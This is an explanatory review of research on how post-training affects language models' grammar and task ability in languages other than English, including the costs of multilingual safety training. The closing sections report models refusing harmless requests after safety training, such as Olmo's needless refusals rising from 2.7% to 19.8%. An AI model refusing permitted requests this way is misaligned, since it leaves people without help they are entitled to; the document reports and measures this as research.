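The changes look more widespread when every change in a parameter's stored value is counted, not just those above a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold can miscount because most models store parameters in a 16-bit format whose steps are wider for larger numbers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted every change and found that supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of parameters unchanged, while reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming left 36% to 92% unchanged.

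Rounding partly explains why these parameters are unchanged. During training, software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the model. In one reinforcement learning run on a 30-billion-parameter model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that a typical update changed more than 99% of the 32-bit parameters, but only 0.61% still differed after rounding to 16 bits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a single update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a parameter's size to change its 16-bit value, although smaller updates can add up over many steps. The 16-bit count is the one that matters for a model that runs in 16 bits, because changes lost in rounding can't affect its replies.

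The changes are spread throughout the model rather than confined to a part that other languages might not depend on. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar proportions of changed parameters in nearly every layer, apart from a few that only rescale numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tended not to change the directions in which each layer has its strongest effect, while supervised fine-tuning did.

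None of this measures how much room the new behaviour takes. DPO changed 18.6% of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model (about 1.5 billion) and 4.8% in the 70-billion-parameter model (about 3.4 billion). Similar training should not need twice as much room just because the model is bigger, so the count probably reflects training settings such as the learning rate as much as the amount learned.

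Languages share much of what a model learns, as the ATLAS scaling law implies, so a training stage that changes nearly every parameter almost certainly changes some that Hebrew depends on. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test other languages, and changing a parameter does not necessarily remove an ability. If such a change did harm Hebrew, the cause would be drift in shared parameters rather than alignment taking up room that Hebrew needed.

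### Where displacement is plausible

The same arithmetic gives rough limits for other models and datasets. The percentages below assume 2 bits of capacity per parameter and one unpredictable bit per token, with every reply fully memorised. The last column represents the long written reasoning that developers now often include in training data.

| Model size (parameters) | 1 million replies of 300 tokens | 10 million replies of 300 tokens | 1 million replies of 5,000 tokens |
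|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15% | 150% | 250% |
| 8 billion | 2% | 19% | 31% |
| 27 billion | 0.6% | 6% | 9% |
| 70 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |

Based on storage alone, displacement is plausible in models of about a billion parameters or fewer, because even a million short replies could fill a noticeable share of their capacity. It is also possible at 8 billion parameters if the developer uses tens of millions of replies or very long ones, although a model that learns general habits from the replies would need much less room than the table shows. A model of 8 billion parameters or more should need to displace very little to store a million short replies or a typical set of preference pairs.

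The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, so storing a million short replies would take at most 0.6% of its capacity. Yet the model lost about 19% of its above-chance accuracy on Hebrew agreement. The two percentages measure different things, and a narrow skill could lose a far larger share than the model as a whole. But a lack of capacity would not explain why the loss fell so heavily on Hebrew.

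## How much grammar is lost after post-training?

Chen and Jumelet compared models before and after post-training in 101 languages, including Hebrew. They tested 23 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. On average across all the languages, the largest base models in each family got 81.9% of the sentence pairs right, and their post-trained versions got 78.3%. Gemma 3's average loss was larger, at 4.7 points, and it lost 7.9 points in Hebrew.

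### How the test works

The 121,305 sentence pairs come from *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025). A program made them from treebanks, which are collections of real sentences in which linguists have marked the grammatical role of each word. The program finds a subject and its verb, looks up another form of the verb and swaps it in. In one English pair, the original sentence begins "Many details remain to be worked out", and the altered one has "remains" instead. Other pairs change the person or gender of the verb, and some change a participle.

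The swap sometimes produces an acceptable sentence. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb. The program therefore counts how often subjects and verbs match in the treebank. When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish, so the program keeps the Dutch pattern and discards the Turkish one. It also keeps patterns for which the treebank has too little text to decide. In 14 of the 101 languages, this is true of every pattern, so some of the supposedly wrong sentences in those languages may be acceptable.

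To score a pair, Chen and Jumelet calculate the probability of each sentence by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each word piece after the ones before it. They then compare the two on a logarithmic scale:

margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

The model gets the pair right if the margin is above zero. Because the model never has to answer a question, the test is suitable for base models, which follow instructions poorly.

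### Which languages lose most?

Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages into four tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The top tier has seven languages, including English, Russian and Spanish. The second includes Hebrew, Dutch and Turkish, and the third includes Welsh. The bottom tier has 36 languages, including Abkhaz, Wolof and the extinct languages Gothic and Hittite.

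The table shows the average for the largest model in each family. The accuracies come from Chen and Jumelet, and the last three columns are calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

| Text in Common Crawl (tokens) | Base accuracy | Post-trained accuracy | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% | 8% |
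| 10 million to 1 billion | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% | 25% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% | 64% |
| Over 100 billion | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% | 155% |

Whether low-resource languages lose the most depends on the measure. The bottom tier loses the fewest points but the largest share of its above-chance accuracy, because its base models start only 15 points above chance. Ranking the tiers by proportional increase in error rate reverses that order. The top tier's error rate rises from 2.2% to 5.5%, while the bottom tier's rate is already high and rises only slightly.

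The share of above-chance accuracy, which is the normalized tax, comes closest to measuring lost ability. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the pairs and guesses the rest. Half the guesses will be right, so

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, which gives k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The normalized tax is the share of k lost in post-training. For Gemma 3, k falls from 98% to 92% on the English pairs and from 84% to 69% on the Hebrew pairs.

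Real models that lack a rule sometimes prefer the wrong sentence instead of guessing. In five languages of the bottom tier, the largest Gemma 3 base model gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability on average. Chen and Jumelet calculate the tax separately for each language, excluding languages where the base model is at or below chance. This gives Gemma 3 a tax of 20.6% in the bottom tier, whereas a single tax calculated from the average accuracy of all 36 languages in that tier would be 30%. The two methods differ by less than 1.5 points in the other three tiers, so the bottom-tier figures, including the 18% in the table, are much rougher than the rest.

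The two Gemma families also strongly influence these averages, because they account for two thirds of all the points lost. Without them, the share of above-chance accuracy lost would be about 7% in each of the two lower tiers and 5% in each of the two upper ones. TinyAya, designed for broad language coverage, lost a smaller share in the bottom tier than in any other, so low-resource languages do not inevitably lose much more than the others.

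### Which sentence pairs change?

Averages combine losses with gains, so Chen and Jumelet also compared each model's two versions on individual pairs. Both versions of the largest Gemma 4 model got the same 78.2% of pairs right and the same 4.5% wrong. Another 14.5% went from right to wrong after post-training, and 2.9% went from wrong to right. Losses outnumbered gains in all six families, with ratios ranging from 1.4:1 in Qwen 3.5 to 5:1 in Gemma 4.

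These ratios make the change look more one-sided than it was. Losses always outnumber gains when accuracy falls, and a base model that gets most pairs right has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Gemma 4's base version got 92.7% of the pairs right. Post-training reversed about 16% of those and corrected about 39% of the rest. Random changes to the margins would also flip some answers in both directions and could produce a similar pattern, so the ratios don't show that post-training harms grammar in particular.

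Post-training reversed weak preferences more easily than strong ones. Among the pairs that Gemma 4's base version got right, the median margin was 5.0 for those the model got wrong after post-training and 8.0 for those it still got right. A margin of 5.0 means that the base model made the grammatical sentence about 150 times as probable as the other one, and a margin of 8.0 means about 3,000 times.

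These weak preferences are more common in low-resource languages. For the largest Gemma 3 base model, the margin between the two sentences was at most 1 in either direction for 14.2% of pairs in the bottom tier, but only 2.6% in the top tier. A disturbance of the same size in every language would therefore still flip more answers in the bottom tier.

Weak margins explain only part of the difference. Chen and Jumelet fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a pair will be lost from its margin in the base model, its tier and several features of the sentence, such as the distance between subject and verb. At equal margins, the odds of losing a pair were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the bottom tier than in the top tier, depending on the family. If a pair in a top-tier language had a 5% chance of being lost, a comparable pair in a bottom-tier language would have an 11% to 18% chance.

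This is better evidence than the tier averages that low-resource languages are more fragile, because it doesn't depend on choosing between points and shares. It also held in all six families, including TinyAya. A possible weakness is that the statistical model leaves out how each language's words split into pieces. Jumelet and colleagues found that a correct verb form is at a disadvantage when it splits into more pieces than the incorrect one. If this happens more often in rare languages, equal margins may not reflect equally secure knowledge.

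Rare grammatical forms were also lost more often. After post-training, Gemma 4 got wrong 37.4% of the pairs it had previously got right involving the dual, a form that some languages use for exactly two people or things. The figure was 21.5% for the plural and 11.7% for the third person. Drift could produce this pattern by disturbing weakly learned rules most. Displacement could also produce it if new behaviour mainly replaces what a model seldom uses, so the pattern doesn't favour either explanation.

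### Does the chat format explain the loss?

Some of the English pairs that Gemma 4 lost are surprisingly easy. After post-training, it gave "The points system act as a guide" a higher probability than the version with "acts". In 37 of the 43 English pairs it lost, no noun between the subject and the verb could have caused confusion. Its English score fell from 98.4% to 93.5%. If it made errors at that rate when writing, it would choose the wrong verb form about once in every 15 such sentences, and users would notice, so the test may exaggerate the loss of English grammar.

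The prompt format is an obvious possible cause of the difference in scores, because Chen and Jumelet used a chat format, which adds markers to separate a user's message from the reply, only for the post-trained models. Scoring those models on bare sentences too would have shown how much the format mattered. The study's appendices report checks for problems with small test sets and imperfectly translated prompts, but not this comparison.

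Jumelet and colleagues tried different chat formats for Gemma 3 and saw no improvement, so an unlucky choice of format probably did not cause the lower score. Chat formats in general might still lower it. The English test in *FreqBLiMP* is more informative because it used the probability of the sentence itself for both base and instruction-tuned models, including the largest Gemma 4 model and Llama and Qwen models with about 70 billion parameters. Accuracy still fell after instruction tuning, so a difference in format cannot be the only cause, at least in English. But using the same format for both is not entirely fair either, since a chat model rarely has to continue a bare sentence.

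Format can also change the size of a margin without changing which model does better. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well the rankings of Qwen2.5 models matched a reference ordering. Switching to the chat format greatly increased the margins of two instruction-tuned models, but the instruction-tuned version still beat its base model at every size. The task did not test grammar, so the result is only a hint that a comparison between base and post-trained models can hold when the format changes.

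Chen and Jumelet's data show how much the format can matter for base models. In 4 of the 23 comparisons, all involving Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the post-trained version scored higher than the base model. The largest reversal was in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which scored 72.2% before post-training and 78.2% after. The same base model scored 81.9% when a short statement naming the language, usually in that language, came before each test sentence. With this cue, all 23 base models scored higher than their post-trained versions.

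Adding one sentence therefore changed a score by nearly ten points, almost three times the average loss after post-training. Post-training probably does lower the scores, since the base models lead so consistently with the cue. The size of the drop is less certain, because the post-trained models were still in their chat format. The format alone could account for a loss of two or three points in a single language, and for part of even Hebrew's 7.9-point loss.

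### Is subject-verb agreement a good test of grammar?

MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, mostly between subjects and verbs. It doesn't include Chinese or Japanese, which have no agreement of this kind. In the languages it does include, agreement may be one of the easier parts of grammar.

In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 sentence pairs that cover six aspects of standard usage. Average accuracy was 95.1% for subject-verb agreement, 84.5% for the forms of nouns after numerals and 76.8% for the case that a verb requires. It was only 15.3% for the vocative, the form used to address someone. Standard Ukrainian requires "Olezhe" for addressing a man named Oleh, but the models usually gave "Oleh" a higher probability. A score so far below 50% shows that a model without a rule may not guess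 at random, although the normalized tax is based on the assumption that it does.

Three of the models had received extra training on Ukrainian, and Babarytskyi and colleagues compared two of them with the exact models they were built from. The agreement score did not change. Almost all of the improvement was in the vocative and in avoiding phrases copied from Russian. An agreement test alone would have missed the effect of this training, and it could just as easily miss a loss after post-training if the loss was in harder or less common parts of the grammar.

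Tests that go beyond agreement also show losses. The English pairs in *FreqBLiMP* cover 67 kinds of contrast, including which verbs can be made passive and what "herself" can refer to. On *UrBLiMP* (2025), a set of Urdu sentence pairs covering several grammatical patterns, the base versions of Gemma 3 did significantly better than the instruction-tuned versions at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Neither test shows whether agreement declines more or less than other parts of grammar in most of the 101 languages, and no comparable test covers that many.

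### Small test sets and undisclosed recipes

The number of pairs per language ranges from 7 in Gujarati to 4,615 in Old Russian, but every language counts equally in the averages. In Tupinambá, an extinct language of Brazil with nine pairs, the largest Gemma 3 model got one pair right before post-training and none afterward, a loss of 11 points. English has 770 pairs, so its 3-point loss represents about 23 pairs.

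Such noise has little effect on the overall average, whose standard error Chen and Jumelet estimate at no more than half a point. To see how much it affects the bottom tier, they recalculated Gemma 3's normalized tax while removing the languages with the fewest pairs one at a time, until 12 of the 24 that had scored above chance were left. The tax for the largest model stayed between 17.2% and 20.6%. This was always higher than in the other tiers, but its uncertainty range overlapped with the next tier's. There is therefore fairly strong evidence of a loss in the bottom tier, but not that this tier loses the most.

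The tiers are approximate because Chen and Jumelet had to use Common Crawl as a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers have not released. A model may have been trained on far more Welsh or Wolof than Common Crawl suggests if its developer collected extra text in those languages. The developers have not released their full post-training data and methods either, so the study cannot attribute a larger loss to English-heavy data, safety training or any other part of post-training.

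The earlier study by Jumelet and colleagues included OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data and code. Post-training lowered the average accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version from 82.7% to 81.5%. For this model, low-resource languages lost the most even in raw points. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points in the least common 60% of languages, 1.0 point in the middle 30% and 0.6 points in the most common 10%.

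Across all 42 models in that study, post-training lowered accuracy by an estimated 3.3 points after accounting for model family and size. Chen and Jumelet found a similar drop of 3.5 points for the largest models, but the two studies share an author and use nearly the same test, so any flaws in the test could affect both. Because OLMo 2's data and code are public, researchers could repeat its post-training, changing one component at a time, to see whether the low-resource languages still lose the most.

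## When does post-training improve other languages?

Grammar scores usually fall after post-training, but scores on practical tasks often rise, even in languages that make up little of the training data. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 with their base model, Llama 2, and Starling and Zephyr with theirs, Mistral. All four chat models had about 7 billion parameters, and their developers intended them mainly for English.

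The tests covered Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. On multiple-choice questions about a short passage, alignment significantly raised scores in most languages and significantly lowered them in none. Results were more mixed when the models had to copy the answer out of a paragraph. Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four models got worse in Bengali, by between 0.8% and 12.7%.

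Ryan and colleagues traced this difference to the SFT data. Language-detection software showed that 13.1% of Tülu's data was not in English, although its developers had meant to use English. Most of the non-English data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. Bengali accounted for only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million messages and none of Zephyr's.

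The data could explain the pattern, but these were finished models that also differed in other ways. The most useful comparison is between Starling and Zephyr, because both started from Mistral. On the copying test, Starling improved in most languages while Zephyr declined. If the two are about equally well aligned, Mistral had enough capacity to become an assistant without Zephyr's losses.

### Adding a second language

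*English is Not All You Need* describes a more controlled experiment with 220 supervised fine-tuning runs. The researchers started from five base models: Qwen 3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. In each run, they taught a model either to solve maths word problems or to make API calls, which are exact instructions to another program, such as a calculator. Neither task involves preferences or refusals, so the runs show whether learning a new skill harms performance in other languages, not whether safety training does.

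The researchers trained models on 22 mixtures of one to ten languages. Each language in a mixture had its own version of the same examples, 10,000 for maths and about 3,200 for API calls, so adding a language never reduced the amount of English. They then tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili, and in Telugu, which was in none of the mixtures.

Training in almost any language raised scores in all of them. Across all the runs, a base model scored about 11 percentage points lower than a fine-tuned one, after accounting for factors such as model size and task. Adding one more language to the English data usually helped further:

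| Language tested | How often English plus one language beat English alone | Median gain, API calls | Median gain, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 87.5% (35 of 40 comparisons) | 9.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Another language besides English | 74.4% (119 of 160) | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| English | 75% (30 of 40) | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |

The gains in the added language are unsurprising, because the model was trained in it. The other two rows are stronger evidence against a general trade-off, since they show that training in Bengali, for example, can improve results in Swahili or English.

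A two-language mixture also contains twice as many examples, which may explain some of the gain. But the extra examples were translations of the same problems. The researchers also trained every model for up to six passes and kept its best version, so the English-only models had not stopped training too early.

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar gain. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 1,000 English maths problems, then repeated the training with translations into one more language. The second version raised the average non-English score from 51.7% to 55.8%, and the average for low-resource languages from 29.5% to 36.3%. Adding further languages brought smaller gains.

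### Training in one language, testing in others

Training in a single language can also help many others. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model on maths problems in one language and tested it in ten. Its average score was 31.8% before training, 45.2% after supervised fine-tuning in English and 62.7% after reinforcement learning in English. Reinforcement learning in German produced a higher average, 71.5%. English training helped little in Swahili, where the score rose from 7.3% to 9.5% with reinforcement learning and fell to 6.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

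Supervised fine-tuning on English maths also lowered the model's average score on a science test in English, Chinese and German from 20.6% to 9.8%. The English score fell too, so the damage was not limited to other languages. The original English version of the test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. An average of 9.8% therefore suggests many replies without a usable answer rather than a large loss of scientific knowledge.

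In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study with nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 11 training languages. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to the same problem. A program checks the answers, and training makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely. The problems were 62 kinds of computer-generated puzzle, including arithmetic, mazes and small sudokus. The figures below come from runs that also rewarded reasoning in English.

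On new puzzles of the kinds used in training, training in English raised scores by an average of 25.9 points in English and by 17.3 to 22.9 points in the other ten languages. Training in the tested language worked best on average, especially for low-resource languages. Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points after training in Swahili, but by at most 20.5 after training in any other single language. The models also improved on 30 kinds of puzzle not used in training, with average gains of 5.4 to 11.3 points across all pairings of training and tested language.

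### When training in one language harms another

These averages hide some severe losses, especially in the Qwen 3 models that had already been post-trained. After training in Swahili, the 4-billion-parameter version improved on the kinds of puzzle it had practised, by 22.0 points in Swahili and 3.5 in English. But on unpractised puzzles about English words, such as spelling a word backwards, its score fell by 19.2 points with instructions in English and 14.8 with instructions in Chinese, though it rose by 6.6 with instructions in Swahili.

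The same model's average score on hard maths across 18 languages fell by 25.5 points, although its average on easy maths rose by 1.5. Training in Russian, which is not a low-resource language, caused a similar drop of 27.9 points on hard maths, while training in English lowered the score by only 4.2.

Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, because English training used the same kinds of puzzle and the same number of replies but did far less damage. Each run used 256,000 replies. Even if the model learned several bits from each, it would have learned only about a million bits, while a model of this size can store roughly 8 billion. Drift or masking is more likely. Dobler and colleagues left out the penalty that OpenAI used to keep InstructGPT close to its starting point, and they note that including it might have reduced the losses. They ran each combination only once, so the individual figures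 are uncertain, but all three sizes of post-trained Qwen 3 had large losses on hard maths.

Whether the training looks helpful or harmful also depends on the starting model. In languages other than the training language, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model improved on hard maths from 4.2% to 21.2%, while the post-trained version fell from 39.6% to 21.5%. A comparison using only the base model would have shown only a benefit, because its initial score was too low to fall much.

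### Do smaller models gain less?

If a new skill competed with languages for room, smaller models should gain less in languages other than the training language. Dobler and colleagues' results on easy maths show little sign of this. The table gives the average gain for the Qwen 3 base models:

| Model size (parameters) | Gain in the training language | Gain in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 52.5 points | 51.4 points |
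| 4 billion | 61.0 points | 59.9 points |
| 8 billion | 49.9 points | 49.3 points |

Scores in other languages rose nearly as much as scores in the training language at every model size, and the smallest model gained slightly more than the largest. The largest started from a higher score, so it had less room to improve. Gemma 3 showed similar results, gaining 10.9 points in other languages at 1 billion parameters and 11.9 at 4 billion.

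*English is Not All You Need* found that gains mostly did not shrink as training covered more languages, although displacement also predicts that they should. Scores in low-resource languages kept rising as the number of training languages grew, while those in high-resource languages levelled off. The paper estimates that, overall, going from one training language to ten adds about 4 points, even when the tested language is not among them.

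The one clear exception was the smallest model, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, on API calls. Its scores improved until the mixture reached four or five languages, then declined slightly. This fits the prediction, but the model probably had enough storage. Ten languages supply about 32,000 examples. Even at 300 bits each, they would take up less than 10 million bits, under 1% of what the model can hold. Its maths scores also showed no such decline, although each language added three times as many examples. The model may have lacked some other kind of capacity, or the languages may have interfered with one another during training.

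Dobler and colleagues also trained each model on all 11 languages at once. On the kinds of puzzle used in training, every language improved less on average than it did when the model was trained in that language alone. This is weak evidence of crowding, because the total number of problems stayed the same, so each language got only about an eleventh of the practice.

### How can task scores rise while grammar scores fall?

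A model's score on a task in a given language depends on its ability in that language and on how reliably it gives a usable answer, so post-training can raise the score even while damaging the ability. Suppose a base model's Bengali is good enough to solve 60% of the problems, but it gives a usable answer only half the time. It scores 30%. If post-training reduces the share it could solve to 55% but increases the rate of usable answers to 95%, its score rises to about 52%.

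Huang and colleagues saw something like the first half of this example when reinforcement learning on English problems raised a model's Bengali maths score from 1.2% to 47.5%. The model could hardly have learned Bengali from English maths, so it must already have understood much more Bengali than its first score suggested.

A small amount of data can be enough, which supports the same explanation. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Kew and colleagues in which adding 40 non-English examples made a model follow instructions about as well as training in a single language did. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes the more general superficial alignment hypothesis, that fine-tuning mainly changes the format and style of replies instead of adding new abilities. *M-DaQ* (2025) reports support for this hypothesis in tests covering 18 languages, although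 the effect of adding more data varied by language. Apparent transfer between languages may therefore often be a better fit to the test format, as *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) concludes.

A grammar test based on sentence probabilities does not measure this kind of improvement, because the model never has to answer a question. Chen and Jumelet also used their sentence pairs in a second test, which asked the model to choose the grammatical sentence by replying "1" or "2". For the largest Gemma 3 model, post-training lowered the probability-based score from 84.2% to 79.5% but raised the reply-based score from 73.2% to 74.0%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also got a lower probability-based score and a higher reply-based score after post-training. Across the largest models of all six families, the average reply-based score fell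 by half a point, compared with 3.5 points for the probability-based score.

Post-training may have weakened the models' grammar while making them better at answering questions, so that the two effects nearly cancelled out. Or the probabilities may exaggerate the loss. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) slightly supports the second explanation. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the parts of the network that handle subject-verb agreement were about as similar across languages after tuning as before. But these parts could remain similar even if they all worked less well.

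The task tests also require little writing. They score a letter, a number, a copied phrase or an API call, so a model could make more grammatical agreement errors in Hebrew without scoring lower. The gains are strong evidence that post-training often makes models more useful in other languages, but they don't rule out that the models write worse in those languages.

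## What does safety training cost outside English?

Most of the gains described so far came from training models to solve problems, whereas safety training teaches them to withhold answers. Researchers' main complaint about safety training used to be that it worked badly outside English. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that models gave harmful answers more often to requests in low-resource languages. Further safety training in high-resource languages helped, but training in low-resource languages made little difference. They suspected that the weakness came from pretraining.

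The pattern has since become less regular. Neuwinger and colleagues tested recent open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated variants. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did worse in English, giving harmful answers to 13.0% of the original requests and 5.3% of the translated variants. A developer who wants similar protection in every language therefore has reason to train and test in many of them, and needs to know how that affects the model's other abilities.

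### Refusals in twelve languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* describes the most direct experiment. The researchers started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models that other developers had altered so that they rarely refused. These models gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test requests. The researchers then used DPO to teach them to refuse again.

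The RefusEU dataset supplied 2,889 training pairs in each of 12 European languages, or 34,668 in total. One version of each model trained on all of them and another only on the English pairs. A third used every language except English, and a fourth used only the six that the study calls high-resource (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish). The study calls the other six (Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian) low-resource, although they have far more text online than Swahili or Wolof.

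To check for lost knowledge, the researchers ran Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school, university and professional subjects, in nine of the 12 languages and in Chinese and Korean. They also recorded language adherence, which here means the share of replies to harmful requests that were in the language of the request. The adherence averages in the table are calculated from the figures for each language, because the published averages do not always match those figures.

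| Model and training data | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource | Knowledge score | Adherence, high-resource | Adherence, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before retraining | 59.8% | 59.0% | 52.35 | 97% | 84% |
| 8 billion, all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 52.04 | 67% | 70% |
| 8 billion, English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 52.36 | 87% | 49% |
| 70 billion, before retraining | 67.2% | 68.7% | 72.97 | 100% | 100% |
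| 70 billion, all 12 languages | 0.2% | 0.8% | 72.73 | 98% | 100% |
| 70 billion, English only | 1.2% | 9.1% | 72.88 | 100% | 100% |

Retraining on all 12 languages barely lowered scores on the knowledge exam. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.28 points in the high-resource languages and 0.35 in the low-resource ones, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 0.17 and 0.34. The exam has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Over all the tested languages, the smaller model lost about 1.1% of its score above that level, and the larger one lost about 0.5%.

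A loss this small fits the earlier estimate that 35,000 preference pairs would take up at most 0.13% of an 8-billion-parameter model's storage capacity. It is also too small for us to infer much about its cause. The earlier change that stopped the smaller model from refusing seems to have lowered the score more, since the original Llama model scored 53.48.

### Beyond multiple choice

The smaller model's replies changed much more than its exam scores. After training on all 12 languages, it replied in French to 22.3% of the French requests, down from 97.9%, although a twelfth of its training pairs were in French. After English-only training, it replied in Slovak to 23.4% of the Slovak requests, down from 73.8%. The larger model nearly always replied in the language of the request. Its biggest drop was in Italian, to 86.1% after training on all 12 languages.

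As with InstructGPT's English replies, this does not show that the model has lost its ability to use French. Limited model capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because the English-only version was trained on only 2,889 pairs and still lost much of its adherence in several languages.

The researchers also gave the models 50 short writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5. Training on all 12 languages raised average fluency from 3.18 to 3.39 in the smaller model and from 4.19 to 4.51 in the larger one. But correctness, meaning whether the reply did what the task asked, fell from 2.91 to 2.67 in the smaller model and from 4.34 to 3.82 in the larger one.

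The larger model therefore lost more correctness, especially in the low-resource languages, where its score fell from 4.15 to 3.31. The smaller model's score fell from 2.05 to 1.71, but it started much closer to the lowest possible score. As a share of the starting distance above that minimum, the larger model lost 27% and the smaller one 32%. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the smaller model's published starting scores for fluency and correctness are identical in each of the six low-resource languages, which looks like a copying error.

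Needless refusals could account for part of the drop in correctness. In every training pair, the request was harmful and the preferred response was a refusal, so the models saw no examples of when to help. The study did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. A rise in such refusals could easily fail to show up on a multiple-choice exam, just as the change in language did.

### More languages or more data?

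The 70-billion-parameter model looks clearly safer after multilingual training. It gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones after English-only training, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages.

At 8 billion parameters, the average harmful-answer rate was lower after English-only training (2.5%) than after training on all 12 languages (3.5%). *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* calls the 12-language mixture the safest at both sizes, but its results table supports this only for the larger model. The smaller model's low rate after English-only training may partly reflect its tendency to switch languages, because a refusal counts as safe in any language.

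The comparison also changes both the number of languages and the amount of training data. The 12-language version had twelve times as many pairs as the English-only version, and both went through their data three times. The larger model may have become safer because it was trained on more pairs, rather than because those pairs covered more languages. A run with about 240 pairs in each of the 12 languages would have matched the amount of English-only data.

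The researchers did keep the amount of data fixed when they trained the smaller model on one language at a time. Across all 12 test languages, the average harmful-answer rate was 2.5% after training in English, 3.5% after French and 20.8% after Latvian. Latvian training worked best in Latvian, where the rate fell to 8.1%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests. This partly agrees with the finding by Shen, Tan and colleagues that safety training in low-resource languages achieves less, although the Latvian training still removed most of the harmful answers.

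### A larger cost in mathematics

Neuwinger and colleagues found greater drawbacks when they trained models on their own multilingual safety data. They first used supervised fine-tuning on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data, then DPO with replies sampled from the model itself. The harmless requests were worded much like harmful ones, so the researchers could also measure needless refusals.

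The table shows four instruction-tuned models before and after both stages. The safety columns are averages over many languages. MMLU is the original English version of the knowledge exam, and GSM8K is an English set of school maths problems.

| Model | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
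| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 70.2 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

After safety training, all four models became worse at maths, and three also lost between 4.8 and 8.4 points on the knowledge exam. Needless refusals fell in both Apertus models but rose sevenfold in Olmo. The absolute rates of needless refusal are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless request was harmless.

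Nearly all the loss in ability came from supervised fine-tuning, for which Gemma 4 wrote the refusals and the helpful answers. Llama's maths score fell from 84.0 to 67.9 in that stage, then rose slightly during DPO. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data was not good enough to preserve the models' maths, so the harm may not come from the safety examples at all. Training on the general data alone would help to show whether they are right.

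The drop in maths scores also depended on the starting model. Safety training lowered the Apertus base model's score by only 3.0 points, from 49.9 to 46.9, compared with 11.9 points for the instruction-tuned version. Both finished with similar harmful-answer rates. The instruction-tuned model had gained much of its maths ability in earlier post-training, and safety training seems to have undone a good part of that gain.

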